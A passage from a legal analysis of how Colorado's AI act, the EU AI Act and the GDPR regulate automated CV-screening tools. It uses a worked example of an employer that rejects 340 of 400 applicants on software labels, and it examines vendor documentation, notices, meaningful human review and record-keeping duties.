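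The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments calling for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified. In Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that a right to human review needs more than an invitation to appeal, because applicants must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. Thornhill therefore asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what reviewers considered.

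The two camps disagree more about cost than about principle. Having a person write a specific reason for each of 340 rejections is expensive, but a generic reason gives the applicant nothing to contest.

### What the vendor must supply

The act requires a vendor to make five things available to each employer that uses its tool:

- a general statement of the intended uses and the known harmful or inappropriate uses;
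- the categories of data, including personal data, that trained the tool, as far as the vendor knows them;
- the known limitations, including risks and circumstances in which employers should not use the tool;
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and, where applicable, meaningful human review;
- the information that the employer reasonably needs for its notices to applicants.

These duties arise only if the vendor marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to materially influence decisions such as hiring. PageUp cautiously calls itself a "potential Developer", which allows it to deny this, but its June post about the AI's influence on hiring makes the denial difficult.

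The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* adds detail to the list. The department revised this draft twice, so an employer should take exact wording from the adopted text. The vendor must name the types of decision for which the tool is and is not intended. Its instructions should specify what data the tool needs, how to monitor it using both aggregate data and individual cases, and how to find the main factors behind a particular output. For the five-band tool, useful instructions might tell the employer to track the monthly share of applicants in each band and explain how a recruiter can see which skills the model found in a given CV and which it missed.

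Under the August draft, a vendor could withhold information only if it is a trade secret or protected by another law, and would have to cite the legal authority for withholding it. Even for a trade secret, the vendor must supply enough information to meet the act's requirements in a form that does not reveal the secret. PageUp would probably not have to publish its scoring formula, but it could still explain, if true, that missing one heavily weighted skill may move an applicant down two bands.

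Many recruitment tools run on a language model that another company built. The August draft calls a vendor a "midstream developer" if it builds someone else's covered technology into its own product. Such a vendor must reasonably obtain the upstream company's documentation and pass it on. The draft gives the example of a business application built on third-party language models. However, the upstream company may have nothing to pass on. Under the act, the maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or documented the component for use in a covered tool, and it is exempt if it does not actually know about the integration. The maker of a general-purpose model can often truthfully say that it did not build the model for hiring. The draft seems to allow for this, since its example requires the vendor to obtain documents "to the extent possible".

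Vendors must also notify each employer of material updates and of changes to the tool's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation, within a reasonable time. An update is material if the vendor should know that it is likely to affect the outputs in a way that matters for the intended use. For example, a new language model that moves applicants between bands would be material.

### PageUp's Colorado entry against the list

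PageUp is strongest in describing uses, and its list of inappropriate uses comes close to what the August draft requires. The main gap is that the word "triage" leaves unclear whether reading only the top bands is a proper use.

The act requires vendors to disclose the categories of data used in training. Three questions are easy to confuse here: what the language model originally learned from, whether customers' data trains later versions, and what the tool reads when it evaluates an applicant. PageUp's assurance that demographic and biometric information does not generate the evaluation concerns the last question, so it does not help to satisfy this requirement. Neither does a list of what a CV contains. The duty covers only what the vendor knows, and a vendor that licenses its model may know little. In that case it should tell customers so, because otherwise they cannot tell whether it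 lacks the information or left it out. The August draft would also require enough detail for an employer to tell whether the training data included sensitive or biometric data.

PageUp's warnings about limitations are useful, but none would lead a recruiter to suspect that the tool may undervalue people who write short CVs. PageUp may not have tested for this, and the act covers only known limitations, so a vendor that tests little will have little to disclose. This is a weakness of both the law and PageUp's statement.

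The page is weakest on instructions, because PageUp gives no guidance on how to review an individual case. The monthly bias audits are a form of monitoring but do not cover the employer's own applicants. An employer that received only this page would have good reason to ask PageUp in writing for the instructions on monitoring and human review that the act describes.

The employer must be able to state in its notices to applicants the tool's name, its version number if it has one, the vendor's name, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used. The names are easy to supply, but PageUp's page has no version number, and its Australian and Illinois entries conflict on addresses. A Colorado employer should get a written answer on that conflict before listing the data for applicants.

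PageUp promises to notify customers of material changes through its help portal. The act allows a vendor to publish its update notices as public release notes if it gives every employer "direct notice" of the publication. The act does not define "direct notice", but a portal that sends each customer a message would probably qualify. A page that customers have to check for changes would not, on any natural reading of "direct". A public page is enough for the five basic items, because the vendor only has to make them available.

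### The notice within 30 days

An employer must notify applicants before using a covered tool, and a prominent public notice near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it, explain how to request further information, and set out the applicant's rights to correct personal data and to ask for human review.

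The August draft would require this notice to give the principal reasons for the rejection, and citing the employer's internal standards or policies would not be enough. If a score was a principal reason, the employer would have to disclose it. An employer that could not explain how the tool influenced the decision would not comply. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses a tool to select 10 interviewees from 87 applicants, then sends the other 77 notices under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, adding the information that Colorado requires. The department therefore evidently regards not getting an interview as an adverse outcome.

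By the same reasoning, the employer with 400 applications must send at least 340 notices that accurately describe the tool's role. In the draft's sample wording for comparable decisions in housing and lending, an automated system "was the sole basis" for the decision. That wording would be accurate here, but by using it the employer would document the use that PageUp warns against. It would be misleading to write instead that a recruiter made the decision with the help of software.

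Applicants can request further information, and according to Staney, the adopted rules give employers 15 days to answer. The interim draft entitled people to see their final score or classification as part of their personal data. Crenshaw objected that a person could use disclosed scores to work out how a vendor's model operates. This worry is stronger for fraud detection than for hiring, where learning that the job requires a certain skill seems harmless. The act lets applicants correct the data behind a score, such as a qualification that the software misread, but not the score itself. Under the August draft, they can then have the employer repeat the decision with the corrected data.

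### The review and its record

The act defines meaningful human review in four parts. The reviewer, whom the employer designates and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- be trained to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the tool's intended use, limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors.

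The vendor can supply much of the last item and some of the training material, but the employer has to supply the rest. For a rejected applicant, the primary evidence would normally be the CV, the cover letter and anything the applicant adds with the request. The label is primary evidence only of what the software did.

The August draft adds that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor reports to the person who did. Managers must not steer the reviewer or retaliate afterwards, and no ADMT may assist in the review. Staney reports that the adopted rules keep the ban on ADMT and also require the employer to confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. A reviewer who checks a "Poor Match" by reading an AI summary of the CV would probably violate that ban.

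The draft is less convincing on what the reviewer has to examine. It lets the reviewer either check whether the tool worked properly or look at the evidence afresh. In one example, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only confirms that the tool applied the credit-score threshold correctly. That may be adequate for a numerical threshold, but it works less well for matching CVs, because the reviewer has to read the CV to find out whether the model missed a skill. Allowing a review of the tool alone also fits poorly with the act's definition, which requires every reviewer to consider primary evidence.

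Employers can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, but the August draft requires them to prove this with specific evidence. Relevant factors include the harm to the applicant, the employer's size and the marginal cost. If a tenth of the 340 rejected applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes including written reasons, the 34 reviews would take a little over 11 hours. A large employer would struggle to show that this is commercially unreasonable for a permanent job, but a shop with three employees might succeed.

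After each review, the August draft requires the employer to keep a record showing:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training;
- the times of the review;
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything from the applicant;
- the reviewer's access to the tool's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors;
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output;
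- a written justification for that result.

This is a much better record than a sign-off because someone reading it two years later could check whether the reviewer was qualified, how long the review took, and whether the reasons fit the evidence. Thornhill's comment helps identify one flaw, which is that the draft asks for the evidence *available* to the reviewer, so an entry listing the CV would be correct even if the reviewer never opened it. The written justification partly fixes this, since a reason such as "six years of intensive care nursing, which the tool did not credit" can only come from reading the file. An employer could fix it fully by adding a field for the documents the reviewer actually read.

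The draft also treats a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. This is fair, but confirmed rejections will probably outnumber reversals even where reviewers are careful, so an employer should not measure its reviewers by how often they overturn decisions. The reasons given for the result are better evidence, and the draft requires them to be specific to the applicant rather than restate how the tool generally works. The applicant also receives these reasons, along with the result, the type of review and the factors considered.

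### Liability

The act gives applicants no new right to sue, but they can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. In such a suit, if a covered tool materially influenced the decision, the court determines the relative fault of the vendor and the employer. The vendor is liable only to the extent that the employer used the tool in a way the vendor "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for".

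A transparency statement therefore helps to determine the vendor's own liability. PageUp can hope to avoid liability for each use it lists as inappropriate. If a customer used the labels to decide redundancies and faced a discrimination claim, the warning against termination decisions would be cited against it. But other documents count too. The act joins the items in its list with "or", so the vendor appears to remain responsible for a use it advertised, even if a help page discourages that use. It is hard to predict who would win if a court had to consider the 340 unread applications. PageUp would cite its advice against using the label as the sole factor, and the employer would cite the promise that the tool helps recruiters to triage applicants.

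Contracts can only partly change how liability is divided. If a court attributes 30 per cent of the fault to a vendor whose model undervalued women's CVs, a clause that makes the employer pay the vendor's share is void. So is a clause that makes the vendor pay for the employer's own discrimination. The act makes an exception for a vendor whose tool the employer used in a way the vendor had not intended, documented or marketed, but only if the vendor complied with its documentation duties. This gives vendors a financial reason to write proper instructions. Both sides may still buy insurance.

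Compliance with the act is no defence under any other law. An employer with perfect notices and complete review records can still lose a discrimination case if, for example, its selection process disadvantaged older applicants without justification. The records may help the employer explain its decisions or help the applicant challenge them.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the Attorney General can enforce the act's duties on documents, notices and reviews. If a violation can be cured, the Attorney General must first issue a notice and allow 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This right to cure expires at the start of 2030. An employer can easily post a missing public notice within the 60 days, but it cannot really replace a missing review record, because nobody can reconstruct what a recruiter read and thought a year earlier.

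Enforcement is on hold for now. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law, and according to Tech Jack Solutions, Attorney General Philip Weiser agreed on 27 April to a stay of enforcement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October, and Staney reported in December that the court order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Both apply the suspension to the new act. Weiser agreed to it before that act existed, however, so whether it covers the new act may be open to argument. The order pauses enforcement but does not change the act's effective date. An employer that waits for the ruling could have only two weeks to start keeping records, and would have no records of the decisions it had already made.

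### What the employer with 400 applications should keep

Employers must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after each decision. Vendors must also keep records for three years, but counted from when each record is created. A vendor that wrote its instructions in January 2027 could discard them in January 2030. An employer that relied on the same instructions for a rejection in December 2029 would need them until December 2032, so it should save its own copy.

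| Record | Why the employer needs it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copies of the vendor's documents and update notices, with the tool version used for the vacancy | To show what the recruiter could know, and to answer applicants' questions | Vendor writes them; employer saves them |
| The skills and weights set for the job, and who checked them | To explain each label | Employer, from the vendor's software |
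| The public notice about the tool, and the dates it was online | To prove notice before use | Employer |
| The decision to read only the top two bands, with the person responsible and the reason | To describe the tool's role accurately | Employer |
| For each of the 60 files read: reader, time spent, material read apart from the label, result and reason | To rebut the presumption of influence | Employer |
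| Each rejection notice and the date it went out | To prove compliance with the 30-day limit | Employer, with the vendor's information on the tool |
| Each request for information or review, with the dates of the replies | To prove compliance with the 10-, 15- and 45-day limits | Employer |
| The full record of each human review | To show that the review was meaningful | Employer |
| Evidence of cost and capacity for any review refused | To show that the review was not commercially reasonable | Employer |

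Not every row comes directly from the act, which mentions version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risk. The fuller review record comes from the August draft. An employer does not need the log of the 60 files if it accepts that the act covers its tool and sends notices to everyone it rejects. This will be simpler for many employers, who would otherwise have to defend the recruiter's independence separately for each applicant.

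No such choice exists for the other 340. The employer can have someone read their files, which would take just over 28 hours at five minutes each. Or it can send 340 notices explaining that the software's label determined the outcome, then review the cases of those who ask.

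## The EU AI Act: human oversight in technical files, instructions and employers' records

The European Union's AI Act regulates hiring software much as product-safety law regulates lifts or toys. Before selling a tool, the vendor must design it for human oversight, document how that oversight works, and declare that the tool meets the act's requirements. The employer must then assign suitable people to oversee it. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties for employment tools to 2 December 2027, eleven months after Colorado's take effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows the current text.

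### Why hiring tools count as high-risk

The act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. The employment entry covers AI that vendors intend for recruitment or selection, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers AI for decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

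An employer cannot change this classification by using the tool carefully. In Colorado, a decision may fall outside the law's scope if a recruiter independently reviews other evidence. Under the AI Act, however, the classification depends on the vendor's "intended purpose", which the act defines to include uses described in promotional and sales materials as well as instructions. PageUp tells prospective customers that Skills Matching assesses each applicant individually and produces a "fit classification for every candidate". This describes evaluating candidates, and a more modest sentence on a help page would not easily outweigh it.

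Vendors do have a possible way out. Under Article 6(3), a tool on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. The exception applies if the vendor intends the tool to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
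- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

Software that converts every CV into the same format probably performs a narrow procedural task. The vendor of a five-band tool might argue that its labels merely prepare for the recruiter's assessment. But the exception is never available to a tool that profiles people. The act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A vendor could argue that matching skills only sorts facts that applicants supplied. PageUp would struggle to argue this, because it describes an evaluation that "aims to predict how a given applicant fits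 the job skills criteria".

A vendor that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before it sells the tool, show that documentation to regulators on request, and register the tool in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, kept this registration but removed the summary of the vendor's grounds from the entry. An employer that looks up such a tool will see which condition the vendor relied on, but will have to ask the vendor why it thinks the condition applies.

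### The new date, and tools already on the market

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gave vendors and employers another 16 months to comply for the uses listed in Annex III, and moved the date for AI inside regulated products such as toys and lifts to August 2028.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to vendors and users of an existing tool only if its design changes significantly after the new date, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) takes to be 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council explain that whether a tool counts as existing depends on when the vendor first put that type and model on the EU market. An employer that buys an unchanged tool in 2029 could therefore be free of these duties because another customer bought the same tool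 in 2027. Vendors and users of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

This rule suits machines better than online software, which vendors update often. Workday's August 2026 update, which made a language model assign the final grade, would probably end the exemption if a vendor made a similar change in 2028. Replacing one version of a language model with the next is harder to classify, because the documented design may stay the same while dozens of applicants move to a different band. Vendors will have a reason to release large changes before the deadline and to describe later ones as minor. An employer should ask its vendor when the current design first went on sale in the EU and which changes since then the vendor considers significant.

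### Oversight in the vendor's documents

Article 14, on human oversight, is mainly about design. The vendor must make the tool capable of effective oversight while it is in use. It can build some measures into the software and identify others for the employer to carry out. Together these must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
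- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The item on automation bias is unusual because it concerns the state of mind of people the vendor doesn't employ. A vendor can warn recruiters, offer training, or design the screen so that recruiters record their own opinion before seeing the label. Only experiments can establish whether these measures work. The article requires that overseers be able to override the tool, so a vendor could comply fully even if its customers' recruiters never override anything.

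The vendor must describe its choices in the technical documentation, which it must write before the tool goes on sale and keep up to date. Annex IV requires the file to cover, among other things, the tool's version, its general logic and main design choices, any pre-trained model from another company, and the tool's accuracy for particular groups of people. The file must also include an assessment of the human oversight measures needed, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Small and medium-sized vendors can use a simplified form.

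Signed test reports are far better evidence than an undated web page. But the assessment of oversight measures is evidence only of the tool's design, since the vendor first writes it before any employer has used the tool. The file must also describe how the vendor will monitor the tool after sale, which the act defines as collecting and reviewing experience from its use. A careful vendor would include override rates in this monitoring, since today's transparency statements lack them.

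Vendors must keep the technical file available to national regulators for ten years. Employers and applicants have no general right to see it. A public body that enforces equality law can request access through the regulator if it needs the file for its work, so an applicant who suspects discrimination may learn more by going to that body than by writing to the employer.

The employer does receive the instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and to explain the tool's purpose, accuracy, limitations and oversight measures in a form the employer's staff can understand. The instructions are also part of the technical documentation, so a regulator can compare what the vendor told its customers with the vendor's own test results.

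Article 12 requires a hiring tool to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, to help people trace how it functioned and notice risks. It does not list the events the tool must record. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the system must be able to record who they were. The act does not require a similar record of human review for hiring.

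A log might show that a recruiter opened a file at 10.02 and rejected the applicant at 10.03, but it would not normally show why. The vendor and the employer must each keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. With online software, most of the logs are probably on the vendor's servers. If an applicant complains after eight months, the vendor may have lawfully deleted them. Colorado, by contrast, makes employers keep their compliance records for three years. An employer could ask for a longer period in its contract with the vendor, within the limits of data protection law.

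Once the file is complete, the vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states under the vendor's sole responsibility that the tool meets the requirements. The vendor also adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. The registration must include a copy of the declaration and the electronic instructions for use. Only some sensitive uses, such as law enforcement and migration, go into a closed section of the database, so applicants and trade unions should be able to read the instructions that a recruiter is supposed to follow. These instructions could be more useful to them than any voluntary transparency statement.

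### What the employer must do

Under Article 26, an employer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it may organise the work as it likes. Where the employer controls the data that goes into the tool, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. This would seem to cover the job description entered into a matching tool, since a recruiter who pastes in last year's advertisement may cause the tool to search for the wrong skills.

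The employer must also monitor the tool according to its instructions. If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor or distributor and the regulator. The act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. An employer that finds that its software unlawfully marks down older applicants may therefore have to report this immediately, first to the vendor and then to the regulator.

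Before using a high-risk tool in the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell individuals, including job applicants, when such a tool makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Public employers have more to document. They must register their use of the tool in the EU database and carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, describing how they will implement human oversight. The assessment shows only what an employer plans to do. Private companies that provide public services must also complete one. A public hospital would have to put its oversight plan in writing and notify the regulator of the results, whereas a supermarket chain with the same software would not.

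One training duty, in Article 4, already applies. It originally required vendors and employers to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, because the European Parliament and Council considered the stricter duty a burden, particularly for smaller companies. A one-hour course might satisfy the weaker duty, but it would not necessarily make a recruiter competent to oversee a ranking tool under Article 26.

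Article 86 gives people the right to obtain from the employer "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk tool's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the tool's output, has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and, in that person's view, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline and does not require a written explanation. It applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, does not already provide the right.

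The starting date of this right is unclear. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the act's chapter on high-risk AI. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes hiring tools high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, and the exemption for existing tools extends to the act's other chapters. An applicant rejected today therefore probably cannot rely on the right.

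The act is precise about the vendor's records and leaves most of the employer's to the employer.

| Duty | Who has it | What the act requires in writing | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Vendor | A detailed file, including an assessment of oversight measures | 10 years |
| Declaration of conformity | Vendor | A signed declaration | 10 years |
| Instructions for use | Vendor | Instructions with the tool and in the EU database | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
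| Logs | Vendor and employer, each for those it controls | Automatic records of events | At least six months |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and private providers of public services | An assessment, including the oversight plan | Not specified |
| Following the instructions | Employer | Nothing | – |
| Assigning competent, trained people | Employer | Nothing | – |
| Informing applicants | Employer | No set form | Not specified |
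| Reviewing or overriding a particular result | Employer | Nothing | – |
| Explaining a decision on request | Employer | No set form | Not specified |

An employer must have someone in charge of the tool, but Article 26 does not oblige that person to review every rejection or to record the review. The employer must still cooperate with the regulator, and anyone who believes that an employer has broken the act can complain to the regulator. If the regulator asks who oversaw a vacancy two years ago, an employer with no notes and no record of appointment or training will have little evidence beyond people's memories.

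### Self-assessment, standards and certificates

The vendor of an employment tool assesses its own compliance. Under the procedure in Annex VI, it verifies that its quality management system meets the act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. No outside body takes part, although the European Commission has the power to change this. A CE mark on a hiring tool will therefore mean only that the vendor has declared the tool compliant.

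A vendor can follow a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested for use with a particular law. If the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a tool that conforms to it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the regulator must start by assuming that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers. Such a standard would be valuable for Article 14, because "effectively overseen" could mean anything from an override button to a proper experiment with recruiters. Langer, Lazar and Baum drew the same contrast between checklists and empirical tests, and a standard could settle which of them a vendor needs.

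The presumption would not help the employer much, because Article 40 applies it to the requirements for the tool itself. The duties to train recruiters and follow the instructions are in a different section. A tool could conform to every standard even if the recruiter using it has had no training.

Some vendors hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk procedures. A certificate does not create a presumption of conformity, because an international standard has that effect only if it becomes a harmonised standard with a reference in the Official Journal. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not its products, so it cannot establish that a recruiter looking at a "Poor Match" has enough information to notice a mistake. It is reasonable evidence that a vendor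 is well organised, and may help the vendor build the quality management system that the act requires.

A public transparency statement is even weaker proof, because the vendor writes it and nobody else has to check it. But it can count against the vendor, since statements about a tool help determine its intended purpose.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council said the standards for high-risk AI were still late, as were the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt instead. Vendors preparing for 2027 have had to work largely from the text of the act.

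Official guidance is late too. The European Commission was due to issue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but it published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not bind the courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national regulators are expected to follow them.

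Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft deals only with whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves is still to come. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must write guidelines. Employers may eventually get an official view on questions such as how much time counts as the "necessary support" for an overseer, though the act sets no date for it.

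### Was the delay justified?

*European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that the guidelines' lateness played a key role in speeding up the Omnibus. More than 110 businesses in the EU were among those that had lobbied for a two-year pause. The legislators themselves reasoned that the standards, guidance and many national regulators were not ready, and that applying the duties anyway would raise costs out of proportion to the benefit.

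This argument is fair as applied to the vendor's duties. A vendor that had to guess in August 2026 what effective oversight required might have redesigned its screens, retested the tool and rewritten the instructions, then had to repeat the work when the standard came out. A small vendor might have left the market. Applicants would also have gained little from hurried documents that no regulator was ready to read.

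The objection to the delay is that workers and applicants must wait until late 2027 for protections that were due in August 2026, and perhaps much longer if the employer's tool was already on sale. Several of the employer's duties do not depend on a technical standard. An employer can already tell applicants that it uses AI, choose a competent recruiter and give that person time to read files. Defenders of the delay could reply that Article 26 requires employers to follow instructions that vendors have not yet had to write, but that is no reason to postpone the duty to inform applicants.

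The delay therefore seems broader than the reasons for it justify. Legislators could have postponed the design and documentation duties and kept the original date for the simplest employer duties. Existing law, including data protection law, still protects employees and applicants, and the AI Act allows member states to keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers.

### PageUp's statement against Article 13

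In its one-sentence entry for the European Union, PageUp says it is "tracking the implementation of the EU AI Act" to inform its global best practices, and it assures customers that they benefit from the act's safety and transparency measures. It does not say whether it considers Skills Matching high-risk, when the duties begin, or what customers will have to do themselves.

This breaks no rule, because Article 13 does not apply yet, but other vendors have been clearer. *What is the EU AI Act?*, from the candidate-testing company SHL, classifies AI for recruiting, screening and selection as high-risk. Skeeled connects its transparency notice to Article 50 and to the GDPR. Article 50 covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a machine and labelling synthetic content, so a notice that satisfied it could still lack most of what a recruiter needs to oversee a ranking.

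The rest of PageUp's statement describes the same product, so one can compare it with the instructions for use that Article 13 will require.

| Article 13 | What PageUp provides | What a recruiter would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Support for recruiters, with a list of inappropriate uses | Whether reading only the top bands is proper use |
| Level of accuracy, with metrics | Nothing | How often the tool misses a skill or a suitable applicant |
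| Circumstances that may create risks | A warning that results can vary | Which kinds of CV or job cause errors |
| Performance for particular groups | Bias audits by sex and by race or ethnicity | Results by age and disability |
| Input data | CVs and job descriptions | Suitable languages, formats and levels of detail |
| Interpretation of the output | Five labels and a short written summary | What separates one label from the next |
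| Human oversight measures | The option to correct skills and weights | How to review a case and guard against automation bias |
| Collecting and reading the logs | Nothing | What the software records and how to obtain it |

The lack of any accuracy figure is the most serious gap, and it matters which figure the vendor gives. Suppose experts would consider 100 of the 400 applicants suitable, and the tool places 45 of them among the 60 people in its top two bands. The vendor could truthfully report that 75 per cent of the applicants the tool recommended were suitable. But the other 55 suitable applicants are among the 340 whose files nobody opened. An employer deciding how far down the list to read needs to know that the tool missed more than half of the suitable applicants, and it cannot work that out from the 75 per cent figure alone.

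PageUp's tool uses models from the AI company Anthropic through Amazon's Bedrock service. PageUp tells customers that it relies on Amazon's published documentation for information about training data because the makers of the models disclose no further categories of that data. This explanation also partly meets Colorado's requirement on training data.

EU law gives a vendor more ways to find out what data the model behind its tool was trained on. The act requires makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation, including the type and provenance of the training data where applicable. From December 2027, the vendor of a high-risk tool will also need a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it requires. These duties may make it harder for a vendor to tell EU customers only that nobody disclosed the data.

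PageUp has about a year to write instructions that satisfy Article 13. The public statement would be a useful first draft of the parts on purpose and bias testing, but it would not be enough on its own.

### The employer with 400 applications

Suppose the employer with 400 applications advertises a similar job in the EU in January 2028, using a tool that the act covers. The vendor's instructions repeat PageUp's advice that nobody should use the label as the sole basis for a recruitment decision. The recruiter again reads the 60 files in the top two bands and rejects the other 340 applicants on their labels alone.

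The employer would then probably be in breach of Article 26, which requires it to use the tool according to the vendor's instructions. In Colorado, the same advice mainly affects how a court divides fault between the vendor and the employer. The employer's best defence might be that the vendor itself described the tool as a means of triage, if the instructions never explain what triage means.

The vendor could not rely on its warning alone either. It must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a customer who bought the tool to save 28 hours of reading can easily be expected to leave the lower bands unread. The act requires vendors to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to provide controls, information and, where appropriate, training. The software could add a random selection of lower-band applicants to the recruiter's list, or ask for a written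 reason before anyone rejects a batch of unopened files. Either feature would improve oversight and create a record of it.

The recruiter needs competence, training, authority and support. An employer that allows five hours for work that would take more than 33 will struggle to argue that it gave the recruiter enough support to oversee all 400 results. The act does not require a person to read every file, so the employer need not always allow the full time. But it should be able to explain why the time it allowed was enough to notice when the tool was going wrong, which is difficult if nobody opened a lower-band file.

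The employer would have to tell all 400 applicants that it uses the tool. It should keep the same notice, dated instructions and log of files as in Colorado, along with a record of the recruiter's appointment and training. The act does not specifically require a private employer to keep these records, but they are the natural evidence that it complied with Article 26.

If one of the 340 then asks for an explanation, the accurate answer might be that the software found only two of the four required skills, placed the CV in a low band, and nobody read it. The employer can give that answer only if it can find out which skills the software found. The logs may be kept for as little as six months, so the employer would be wise to save that information when it sends the rejection.

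## Data protection and platform work law in Europe: showing that a person really decided

The AI Act's employment rules start in December 2027, but an applicant whom software rejects already has rights under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. Since May 2018, Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. Compliance therefore depends mostly on whether a person decided the particular case, a question that the AI Act leaves open.

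Article 22 binds the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use personal data. In recruitment this is normally the employer. Article 24 requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so an employer with no evidence of how it decided will struggle to meet this duty even if its recruiter was conscientious.

### Why a token check is not enough

Read literally, Article 22 would not apply if an employer had someone click "confirm" under each result, because the decision would no longer be *solely* automated. Europe's privacy regulators closed this loophole in guidelines that they last revised in February 2018. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* explains that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person responsible must have the authority and competence to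 change the decision, and must assess all the relevant data. In an example from IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, Article 22 still applies to a company whose employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

An employer can prove authority with a job description and competence with a training record. Proving that someone considered the relevant data is harder, because that requires a record of each case.

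The guidelines also ask controllers to record how far people are involved in decisions, and at what stage. This record belongs in the data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before risky uses of personal data. The employer with 400 applications would have to write that a recruiter reads the files in the top two bands and nobody reads the others. That entry would be accurate, but it would come close to admitting that no person decided on the unread applications.

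Article 22 permits a fully automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment, since applicants may fear being rejected if they refuse. Contractual necessity is more promising. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. At five minutes each, 20,000 applications would take one person almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. The 400 applications would take just over 33 hours, so it would be difficult to argue that automated rejection was necessary.

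Even where the exception for contractual necessity or consent applies, the employer must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This intervention comes after the automated decision and does not make it lawful if none of the three exceptions applies. An employer that automatically rejects 340 people without an exception therefore cannot make those rejections lawful by offering to review the cases of people who complain.

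### The Uber drivers

The most useful case on proof concerns four drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud. Uber had built its own software and employed the people who were supposed to review the results, so it could not blame a vendor for any missing information.

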